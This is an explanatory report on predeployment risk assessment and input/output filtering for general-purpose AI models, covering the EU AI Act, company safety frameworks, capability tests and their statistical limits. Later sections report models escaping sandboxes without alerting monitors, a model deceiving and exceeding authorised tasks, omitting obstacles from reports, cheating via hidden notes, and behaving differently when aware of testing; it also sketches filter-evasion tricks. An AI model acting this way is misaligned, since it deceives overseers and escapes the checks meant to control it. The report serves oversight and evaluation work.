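# Predeployment risk assessment and input and output filtering for general-purpose AI models

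## What are predeployment risk assessment and input and output filtering?

Predeployment risk assessment and input and output filtering are two ways to limit the harm a general-purpose AI model can do. In a predeployment risk assessment, the company developing a model identifies, tests for and estimates its risks before release, and decides whether they are acceptable. Once the model is in use, input filters check what users send and output filters check what the model produces. Either kind of filter can block an exchange, flag it for review or reroute it.

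A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. Under *Article 3* of the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the provider of such a model is the company that develops it and puts it on the market under its own name. A company that builds someone else's model into its own product, such as a customer-service chatbot, is a downstream provider. A deployer uses a finished product, which the Act calls an AI system, in its work. For example, a bank that buys the chatbot and uses it to answer customers is a deployer. A person who chats with the same model for private purposes is none of these.

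### The model and the product

The model is only one part of what a user deals with. Under *Recital 97* of the Act, a model becomes an AI system only when further components, such as a user interface, are added. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with contributions from over 100 experts, gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise distinction for today's neural networks. It defines the model as the architecture and trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the system as the model plus additional components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs.

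Filters are part of the system rather than the model. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, changes the model's parameters, so every copy of the model includes it. A filter is separate software that somebody has to run, so two products can use the same model and differ greatly in how well filters protect them. When a provider releases an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, it cannot make the people who download it run a filter.

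The distinction between model and system can also determine who is held responsible for a harm. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because system-level components they had added had elicited the behaviour. Sun and colleagues also found the boundary between model and system ambiguous in many of the academic and regulatory documents they reviewed, which contained 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model.

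### Risk, misuse and harmful behaviour

Risk, as defined in *Article 3*, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose a new model added a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected toll would be one death a year, the same as from a fault that is certain to kill one person every year. Most people would not treat these two risks alike, and the legal definition leaves open how to weigh probability against severity. Nobody can reliably estimate the chance of such an attack in practice. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI companies' safety policies, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically have no explicit quantitative risk thresholds. Most companies instead sort models into tiers, largely by capability.

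For the gravest cases the Act has the term systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Help with biological weapons is an example, and so are attacks on critical infrastructure. (Confusingly, Bengio and colleagues use the same words for something else, the broad effects of widespread AI use on jobs and human autonomy.)

People who want to do damage can misuse a model, for instance by having it write malicious code or explain a step in making a weapon. A model can also behave harmfully when the user has asked for nothing wrong. It may invent a medical fact or, when it works as an agent (a model equipped to act on a computer with little supervision), take an action that nobody authorised.

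Misuse and harmful behaviour by the model itself pose different problems for both risk assessment and filtering. To assess misuse, a provider runs capability evaluations, which test what a model can do when someone pushes it. To assess harmful behaviour, it runs propensity evaluations, which test what a model tends to do without being pushed. An input filter can catch a request for help poisoning someone, but it can't catch a harmful answer to an innocent question.

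### The path of a request

Suppose a chatbot user asks how to make a pathogen spread more easily. The request first goes through an input filter, typically a classifier, which is a model trained to sort text into classes such as harmful and harmless. The classifier gives the request a score. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system blocks the request or sends it to a human reviewer or a more restricted model. Otherwise, the request goes to the main model. During refusal training, the provider rewarded this model for declining such requests, including some in disguise, which makes refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee it. If the model answers, an output filter checks the text and can withhold it before it reaches the user.

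The stages partly make up for each other's weaknesses. One trick listed by Bengio and colleagues is to write a harmful request in Morse code. An input filter may not recognise it, but if the model decodes the request and answers in plain English, the output filter only has to detect dangerous content in ordinary text. Engineers call this layering defence in depth. In theory, if three layers each missed one in ten harmful exchanges and their misses were independent, only one in a thousand would get through.

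The misses are not independent, though, because an attacker looks for a trick that beats all three layers at once. Bengio and colleagues describe a user who asks in one conversation how to reach the ignition switch of an old car, and in another which wires to touch together. Neither conversation is harmful on its own, so a filter that examines them separately has no reason to block either.

### The path of a release

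Before releasing a model, the provider works out how it could cause harm and tests for the capabilities that each kind of harm would require. A serious test needs elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most the model can do, for example by giving it tools or removing its refusals. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several companies' predeployment tests could not rule out that a new model would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon.

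The company's next step depends on its frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and which safeguards each one requires. Such frameworks rely largely on if-then commitments, in which the company promises to put certain protections in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. For biological risks, these protections might be filters for dangerous biology, checks on who gets access and stronger security against theft of the model. In 2025, the companies whose tests were inconclusive released their models with additional safeguards.

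The provider also has to test whether its safeguards work. Usually a red team, a group that plays the attacker, tries to get forbidden answers out of the protected system. The provider uses the results to estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. It then decides whether to release the model to everyone, release it only to a limited group, delay the release or abandon it. The frameworks differ on which risk rating rules out release. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, a "high" rating meant no release under Meta's framework, but under OpenAI's it meant that the model needed security controls and safeguards. Bengio and colleagues also note that there is no established way for anyone to validate, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

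After release, the provider monitors how people use the model, looking for signs of misuse and new ways around the safeguards. It may repair a filter or redo part of the assessment based on what it finds.

This sequence shows why neither measure does much good alone. A provider that has not assessed its model does not know what to filter for. Blocking every question about biology or computer security would also turn away students, doctors and the people who defend networks. Without filters, an assessment covers only the bare model, and if that model is capable enough to be dangerous, the only safe choice is to withhold it. Filters give the provider the option of releasing the model with protections, but the case for doing so is only as good as the measurement of how well they work. If a red team gets dangerous help in 90 of 100 attempts on the bare model and in two of 100 on the filtered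 system, the second figure goes into the assessment and may determine whether the provider releases the model.

It also ties the decision to one set-up. If the provider later loosens the filter to avoid blocking harmless users, or publishes the model's parameters, the estimate of residual risk no longer applies to the product people are using.

### What "voluntary standard" can mean

Few governments require any of these practices by law. Much of the work rests on "voluntary standards", a loose term for arrangements that vary widely in how binding they are.

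A frontier safety framework is the loosest of them because it is a company's own policy, which the company interprets and can rewrite. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A pledge to a government is firmer because it involves a second party. Leading AI companies made such pledges to the White House in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers promised to publish safety frameworks for their most capable models. A company that breaks such a pledge risks embarrassment, but the pledge itself carries no penalty.

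Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish technical standards that set out how to carry out a task, such as running a risk management process. Following a standard is voluntary for a company unless a law or a contract refers to it. European law refers to harmonised standards, which a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Under *Article 55* of the AI Act, a provider that complies with a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal obligations the standard covers.

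*Article 55* obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate those models and to assess and mitigate the risks. Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance, and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 serves this purpose. Signing the Code is voluntary, but providers that don't sign must still meet these obligations and show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

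### What experts expected in 2024

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked specialists which measures they thought would work. The lead author is at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. The team listed measures from the literature, refined the list after a workshop in June 2024, and sent a survey on 27 of them to 303 experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and discrimination. Seventy-six experts completed it.

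Respondents rated on a five-point scale how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce risk in four areas: disruption of critical sectors; damage to democratic processes; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats and other serious dangers to public health; and harmful bias. They also picked the ten measures they would combine. They were told to assume that every measure was legally required, well executed and overseen by a competent regulator, which is much more than a company's own policy or pledge can offer.

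The answers record opinions from 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The study did not follow any models or count incidents, so it does not show whether the measures work. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later and larger expert study with 272 participants, ranks 24 risks but does not compare these measures with one another.

| Measure | Agreed it would effectively reduce risk (lowest and highest of the four areas) | Thought it technically feasible |
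|---|---|---|
| Predeployment risk assessment | 70–86% | 99% |
| Third-party predeployment audit | 62–87% | 98% |
| Input and output filtering | 51–84% | 98% |
| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 70–91% | 98% |

In a third-party audit, a government or an independent body gets technical access to the model before release and judges for itself how safe it is. Almost two thirds of respondents included such audits in the ten measures they chose. Their comments on providers' own assessments help explain this support, since several feared that a company with a financial stake in a release would be inclined to approve it. Respondents also had doubts about audits, mainly because there were no standard methods for many risks.

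Filtering has the widest spread in the table, and the comments again suggest a reason. Several experts expected filters to work against biological or cyber threats, where dangerous text is fairly easy to describe. Many doubted that a filter could recognise bias or a threat to democracy, and some thought filters would stop the average user more reliably than a determined attacker.

The high feasibility percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. Respondents could only mark a measure "not feasible" or leave it unmarked, and the percentages count those who left it unmarked. Industry experts, who would have to build and run these measures, made up 17.2% of the people Uuk and colleagues approached but only 7.9% (six people) of those who completed the survey.

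## How does a developer assess a model's risks before release?

There is no standard procedure for assessing a general-purpose AI model, but the published procedures follow similar steps. The developer lists the ways the model could do harm and writes scenarios for the worst of them. It identifies the capabilities that would make those scenarios realistic, then tests whether the model has them. It uses the results to estimate how much harm the model might add, allows a margin for error and decides whether to release the model. Most of the difficulty is in the later steps, because the harm depends on how people use the model, and the tests measure only the model itself.

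### From a list of harms to a threshold

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to start by listing the reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses of a model and asking which of them could end in catastrophe. The guidance, from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts a general framework by the US standards agency NIST. The list should include harms that nobody intends. For example, if thousands of products run on one model, they can all fail in the same way at the same time. Barrett and colleagues also want developers to keep track of important risks that nobody can measure yet, because these are otherwise easily left out of the assessment.

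Developers test specific scenarios because a category such as "biological weapons" is too broad to test. A scenario specifies the people involved, their skills and resources, and the steps they would have to complete. A biology graduate trying to grow a known virus in a rented laboratory needs different help from a well-funded team trying to design a new one. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a separate threshold for each case. CB-1 concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, where the model would have to substitute for scarce experts.

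Thresholds like these describe capabilities because a developer can test a capability but can't directly observe a risk. Setting them before the tests also makes it harder to explain away an awkward result. OpenAI's top threshold for cybersecurity is called Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

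### What the tests measure

The cheapest test is a set of questions with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists several for biology, including ProtocolQA Open-Ended, which covers laboratory procedures, and TroubleshootingBench, which covers diagnosing failed experiments. A system card is the document in which a company describes a new model's tests and safeguards. Question sets measure knowledge, and current models score well on them. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 0.574 on a test of virology troubleshooting with images, compared with an expert baseline of 0.221, according to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's system card.

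A benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity benchmark. A perfect score gives only a minimum estimate of the model's ability. To judge whether GPT-6 Astra was Critical for cybersecurity, OpenAI had to replace a benchmark that had become too easy for the model with new problems, and it added expert-led tests.

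In an agent task, evaluators give the model tools and a goal and score what it gets done. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on a separate, open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on. METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities with these tasks and said it would need more hard ones. It concluded, partly from other evidence, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

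In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get useful help from the model with a dangerous project and judge whether that help would work. A virologist may notice that a plausible protocol leaves out an essential step, or that the model has offered something no question set covers. The results depend on who the experts are and how long they spend, so they are hard to compare across models. Other red teams use similar methods to attack a finished product's safeguards, but their purpose is to test the safeguards.

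An uplift study measures how much a model helps people. In the simplest design, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups, give only one group the model, and compare how far each gets with a task. Other studies compare models. In a virology trial described in *Section 2*, participants who used Claude Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, against 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Nobody produced a complete protocol, so even a model that scored more than twice the expert baseline on questions didn't get its users through a written plan, let alone the laboratory work. Participants also did better with the older Opus than with the newer one, which suggests that a difference of one failure may be little more than noise.

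All these tests measure capability. To test propensity, OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the target they were allowed to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the finished product's safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), on the sibling model GPT-6.1 Terra, lists related tests of whether the model respects warnings and whether it avoids honeypots, which are tempting shortcuts that the testers have planted.

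A propensity test needs realistic conditions because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it would in use. In a capability test, the testers try to get the model's strongest performance, even if the set-up is artificial.

### Bringing out what the model can do

A model's failure on a capability test is reassuring only if the testers tried hard to make it succeed. One way to do that is to give the model more computing time. For an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran its capability tests at the highest reasoning setting to get an upper bound on what the model could do. It ran its everyday safety tests, such as those on mental health, at the lowest setting because most people use the model that way.

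Developers also test versions of a model with little or no safety training, because a model that refuses to answer a question about viruses may still be able to answer it, and an attacker may find a way to get the answer. Anthropic used such a version to test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model reports that this version did better than Claude Opus 5 but slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

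Testers can also give the model several attempts at the same task. If it succeeds in 5% of attempts, it has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 (1 − 0.95²⁰). The 64% is more relevant when a user can easily tell which attempt worked, as a hacker trying to break into a system can. The 5% may be more relevant for pathogens, because someone with 20 different recipes may be unable to tell the good one from the others without a laboratory and a lot of time.

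Testers also have limited time, while attackers can work on a released model for months. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) had access for ten business days and used five tasks.

Outside testers can learn more when they get several versions of a model. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version with all its safeguards, one with the biological classifiers switched off, and one with no biological safeguards. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests about evading the screening meant to catch orders for dangerous DNA. The version with all its safeguards refused every such request, so testing only that version would have missed the weakness. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied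 an updated version that refused them all even without the classifiers.

### From a test score to an estimate of harm

Suppose that 1,000 people or groups a year make a serious attempt at some harm. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Without the model, 0.1% of them succeed, which is one a year. With it, 0.5% succeed, or five a year. Releasing the model without safeguards therefore adds four successes a year:

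1,000 × (0.005 − 0.001) = 4

Multiplying the result by the average damage of a success gives the expected added harm. The calculation is simple, but tests can provide little information about most of the numbers it requires.

Developers can't learn from testing a model how many people will attempt an attack. Police and intelligence services know about some attempts, mainly those they stopped. Any estimate of the success rate without the model is also close to a guess, because so few successes are on record.

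Tests can help estimate an attacker's success rate with the model, but only indirectly. If a developer recruited 1,000 volunteers with the model and 1,000 without it, it would expect five successes in the first group and one in the second, and a gap that small could easily be chance. For a real weapon, nobody could run such a trial anyway. Assessors therefore break the path from capability to harm into steps. If an attacker must obtain materials, which works 20% of the time, make the weapon, which works 5% of the time, and deliver it, which works 10% of the time, multiplying these rates gives the original 0.1%. If the model raises the success rate for making the weapon from 5% to 25%, the total rises to 0.5%.

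An uplift study can measure that middle step using a harmless substitute task. With 100 volunteers in each group, the developer would expect about 25 successes in the group with the model and five in the group without it, a difference that would rarely occur by chance.

| Quantity | Invented value | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Serious attempts a year | 1,000 | Guess, informed by police and intelligence work |
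| Success rate without the model | 0.1% | Mostly a guess |
| Help with making the weapon | 5% rises to 25% | An uplift study on a harmless substitute |
| Help with materials and delivery | None | Assumption, which red-teaming can partly check |
| Share of attackers who use the model | 100% | Guess |
| Damage per success | Not set | Modelling of past and imagined events |

The estimate depends as much on the assumptions as on the measurement. If the model also doubled an attacker's chance of obtaining materials, it would add nine successes a year rather than four. If only half of the attackers used it, it would add two. If the prospect of help drew in another 500 attackers, and all attackers used the model, it would add 6.5.

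The estimate also depends on what the model is compared with. If attackers could already reach a 0.4% success rate with a rival's model, releasing this one would add only one success. Successive developers could each reason this way and find their own contribution small. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing the help a novice gets from the model with the help available from tools in 2021.

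Severity is even harder to estimate, because the worst cases can account for most of the average harm and assessors have the least evidence about them. If 99 of 100 successful attempts each killed ten people and the other killed 100,000, the average would be about 1,010 deaths, nearly all from the worst case.

### Allowing for error

A developer can leave a safety margin by acting before a model reaches a dangerous level of capability. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses an alert threshold for this. The company sets the threshold low enough that a model should reach it before the dangerous level, even if the model improves between rounds of tests.

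A developer that is unsure whether a model has crossed a risk threshold can also treat it as if it has. In July 2025, OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT agent System Card* that it would treat the product as High, the level below Critical, for biological and chemical risks. The company had no definitive proof that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it switched on the safeguards for the High level.

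Developers can also build a safety margin into the safeguards. Anthropic temporarily made its cybersecurity filters for Claude Opus 5.5 stricter than it wanted them to be in the long run, while it worked on making them block fewer harmless requests. Such a margin inconveniences ordinary users, which is one reason companies don't make it as wide as possible.

For some risks, a developer has no measured rate to which it can add a safety margin. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks down the risk that a model might work against its developers into a chain of eight claims, with probabilities expressed in words. Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". If that is wrong, it judges its other safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The overall conclusion therefore depends heavily on the first judgement, which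 is based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training and an examination of the new models. Setting out the argument this way at least lets critics see which claim to challenge. The report also includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

The developer then makes what Barrett and colleagues call a go/no-go decision. They recommend that it set its risk tolerance beforehand and record which safeguards it considered and why it chose the ones it did. In the invented example, a company that would tolerate one added success a year could release the model only if it showed that safeguards could bring the number down to that level.

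### The rules at three companies

Developers are supposed to settle much of this in advance in their frontier safety frameworks. The table compares Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It uses the thresholds Anthropic applied in 2026 and the 2025 versions of the other two frameworks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
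| Risks covered | Chemical and biological weapons; misalignment; AI speeding up AI research. The company reports cyber tests separately | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cybersecurity; harmful manipulation; AI research; a more exploratory part on misalignment |
| Main thresholds | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons; a sustained doubling of the pace of AI development | High and Critical in each category | "Critical capability levels", each with an earlier alert threshold |
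| What follows | Stronger filters and security; limits on who gets the less restricted version | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, safeguards during development as well | Stronger security, and a written case that the risk is acceptable before general release |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, under the 2025 policy | Company leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |

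OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for weapons. OpenAI's High level for biology, like Anthropic's CB-1, covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, and its Critical level, like CB-2, largely covers new ones. The companies' thresholds for AI research differ more. OpenAI's High level is for a model whose effect is comparable to giving each of its researchers a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in the pace of development that it can attribute to AI. It can't determine whether that has happened by testing the model alone, because the answer depends on how fast the company's work is going.

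A developer can still release a model that reaches the highest risk threshold. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions and released the model in September 2026. At first it gave only a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity capabilities, and planned wider access for defenders later. The model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, is also Critical for cybersecurity, and High for self-improvement and for biological and chemical weapons, according to system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In these cases, the threshold determined which safeguards came with the release.

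### A system card up close: Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released its strongest model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, on November 9, 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone. Mythos has fewer restrictions, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it. Anthropic explains why it considers this safe enough in the system card it published with the models.

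The main question on biological weapons was whether the model had reached CB-2. Anthropic tested this by having experts use the model on demanding research tasks, including one scenario involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another involving rare earths. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Graders estimated that producing the same reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 of the 16 in the rare-earth scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

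Sixteen hours is two working days, so the graders' estimate implies that the experts worked about seven times as fast with the model. That figure and the participants' statements about what they could have done without the model are both estimates, and the groups were small. The evidence against CB-2 was the poor quality of the work. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model cited literature that was only loosely relevant and overestimated how new small variations on existing work were. Anthropic judged the model very good at reviewing literature and running computational analyses, but poor at recognising what was new and which technical details mattered.

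Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. It had reasoned similarly about Claude Opus 5.5 in September, citing weaknesses that limited how far that model could replace scarce experts. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards regularly, agrees with the conclusion but objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell what score would have changed it. This is a good objection, because each new model is somewhat better than the last, and if Anthropic has no stated pass mark, it can always judge the latest improvement too small to matter. Mowshowitz also doubts that this method would give advance warning of the first model to overcome the weaknesses.

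The judgement on the model's ability to do AI research was more contentious. METR (2026) tested an early version of the model and recorded its observations on September 23, nearly seven weeks before the release. It found that the model was substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 at tasks whose results a tester can verify. The main evidence was a strong result on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR also relied on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one of its researchers. METR thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

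In the card, Anthropic concluded that the model had not triggered its threshold for AI research. Mowshowitz thought this was plainly wrong. Four days before the release, METR had published a separate study based on much more internal information. Mowshowitz summarises its estimate as a speed-up of about 1.9 times at Anthropic, possibly as much as three times, which is very close to the doubling specified in Anthropic's policy. On November 10, the day after the release, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than observations of current models.

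Both statements can be true, because the threshold covers expected as well as observed acceleration. Still, the tests settled little, since the model's scores stayed the same between November 9 and November 10 and the answer depended on whether the company was talking about the present or the near future.

Anthropic kept its rating of misalignment risk at low, treating the new model as an update to its August Risk Report. One of the tests put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Help Net Security reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites a count from the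 card showing that the model's awareness of a test appeared to affect something it did in 43% of the transcripts from another set of behavioural tests.

Anthropic based its case for release on a capability rating below CB-2, a low rating for misalignment, and safeguards on the version open to everyone. The card supports both ratings with tests and expert judgement but, unlike the invented example, gives no numerical estimate of expected harm for either.

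### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, a predeployment assessment led OpenAI to drop its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

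GPT-6.1 Astra's failures were failures of propensity, whereas OpenAI's High and Critical levels sort models by capability and call for safeguards when a model reaches one of them. A filter for dangerous biology won't help much if a model misleads the people it works for, since the harm can come from an ordinary office task. To prevent this, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model or monitor its actions very closely.

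Safety may not have been the only motive. Customers who let an agent use their files and accounts want it to stay within its instructions, so a model that doesn't is also a worse product. But the company gave up a planned release because of its own tests while competing closely with its rivals, which is some evidence that such tests can change release decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases.

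OpenAI released the sibling model GPT-6.1 Terra in late October and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Its resistance to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards, had also weakened during development, and OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refused. The company judged these faults acceptable, unlike those of GPT-6.1 Astra.

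## How far can the results of predeployment tests be trusted?

GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's tests, which consisted of a limited number of runs. How reassuring this result is depends first of all on how many runs there were.

### What a clean record can show

Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance of n independent runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean record is unlikely if p is large, so testers can use one to rule out large values. By convention, they rule out any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value that remains is the 95% upper bound, which solves

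(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

A model that completes 3,000 test runs without a failure could still fail 10,000 times a day in a product that people use 10 million times a day. The real number may be far lower, even zero, but the runs can't show that. More runs would help, but a test in which an agent works for hours or an expert grades a long report is too expensive to repeat three million times.

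The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. If testers run each of 30 scenarios 100 times, they have 3,000 runs. But if failure depends mainly on the scenario, they have effectively tested only 30 cases, and one scenario in ten could still cause failures. The calculation also assumes that someone notices every failure. If the graders miss half of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.2%.

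Above all, it assumes that the tests resemble real use. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is of a kind that nobody thought to test, perhaps because it comes at the end of a very long conversation, and the model fails on all of them. It would fail 10,000 times a day, and testing other requests would not have revealed the problem, however many were tested. The assumption is even weaker for misuse, because attackers deliberately look for a request that works, and can then repeat and share it.

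### Low scores from weak tests

A model can score low on a capability test because it is weak or because the testers did too little to bring out what it can do, a problem evaluators call under-elicitation.

Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, measured how much the testers' effort can matter. They studied a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. A monitor is a model that reviews what an AI agent does and flags anything dangerous. They kept the tasks the same and varied only the simulated attacks. Even when they used a single method to produce the attacks, the share of harmful attempts that the monitor missed ranged from 0.5% to 20.8%, depending on how far they had optimised the attacks. A tester who stopped at the low end would have reported that the monitor missed one attempt in 200, when it could miss one in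 five.

This experiment tested a monitor, but the same reasoning applies to a test of what a model knows about viruses. Testers can keep adding effort and watch the score. If it is still rising when time runs out, they have not found the model's limit. The highest score may not be realistic, though, because attacks produced for a test may differ from what a misbehaving agent would do in use. Griffin and colleagues consider it an open problem to show that the two are similar enough.

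Refusals can also hide a capability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had models try to escape a simulated sandbox without alerting a monitor. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off refused in 64% of runs. When it did try in the most weakly protected sandbox, it escaped unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. If it refused equally often in that sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in only about 16% of all runs there (0.36 × 0.45), but someone who found a way past the refusals could expect a rate closer to 45%.

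Scores can also be too high. In the spring of 2026, a group of OpenAI models that were supposed to be answering questions about cybersecurity cheated by swapping notes on a hidden message board, and staff did not notice for weeks, according to The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026). Anyone who had looked only at the scores would have mistaken the models' cheating for skill at cybersecurity.

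### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. It matters most for propensity tests, where it can make a model look better behaved than it is, but a model could also hide a dangerous capability by doing badly on purpose.

On December 2, 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which draws on its tests of models before release. 凤凰网科技 reported that in 96% of runs of one of these tests, the pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not distinguish a passing doubt from a firm conclusion, or measure whether the model then acted differently.

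The 96% figure also comes only from tests. To show that the model can tell a test from real use, researchers would need the rate in real use as well, because the model might consider whether it is being tested in nearly every conversation, including real ones. Still, the finding means that researchers can't assume the model took the scenario for real. Its good behaviour in such a test could reflect how it would act in real use, or it could be a response to the possibility of being tested.

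Other published percentages measure different things. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The 43% that Anthropic published for Mythos 5.2 is a stricter measure than either of these, because it counts only transcripts in which awareness of being tested appeared to affect what the model did. cheema explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10, with 6 as the cut-off. The same measure gave 32% for Claude Opus 5 and 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the models' behaviour, or even of whether the behaviour got better or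 worse.

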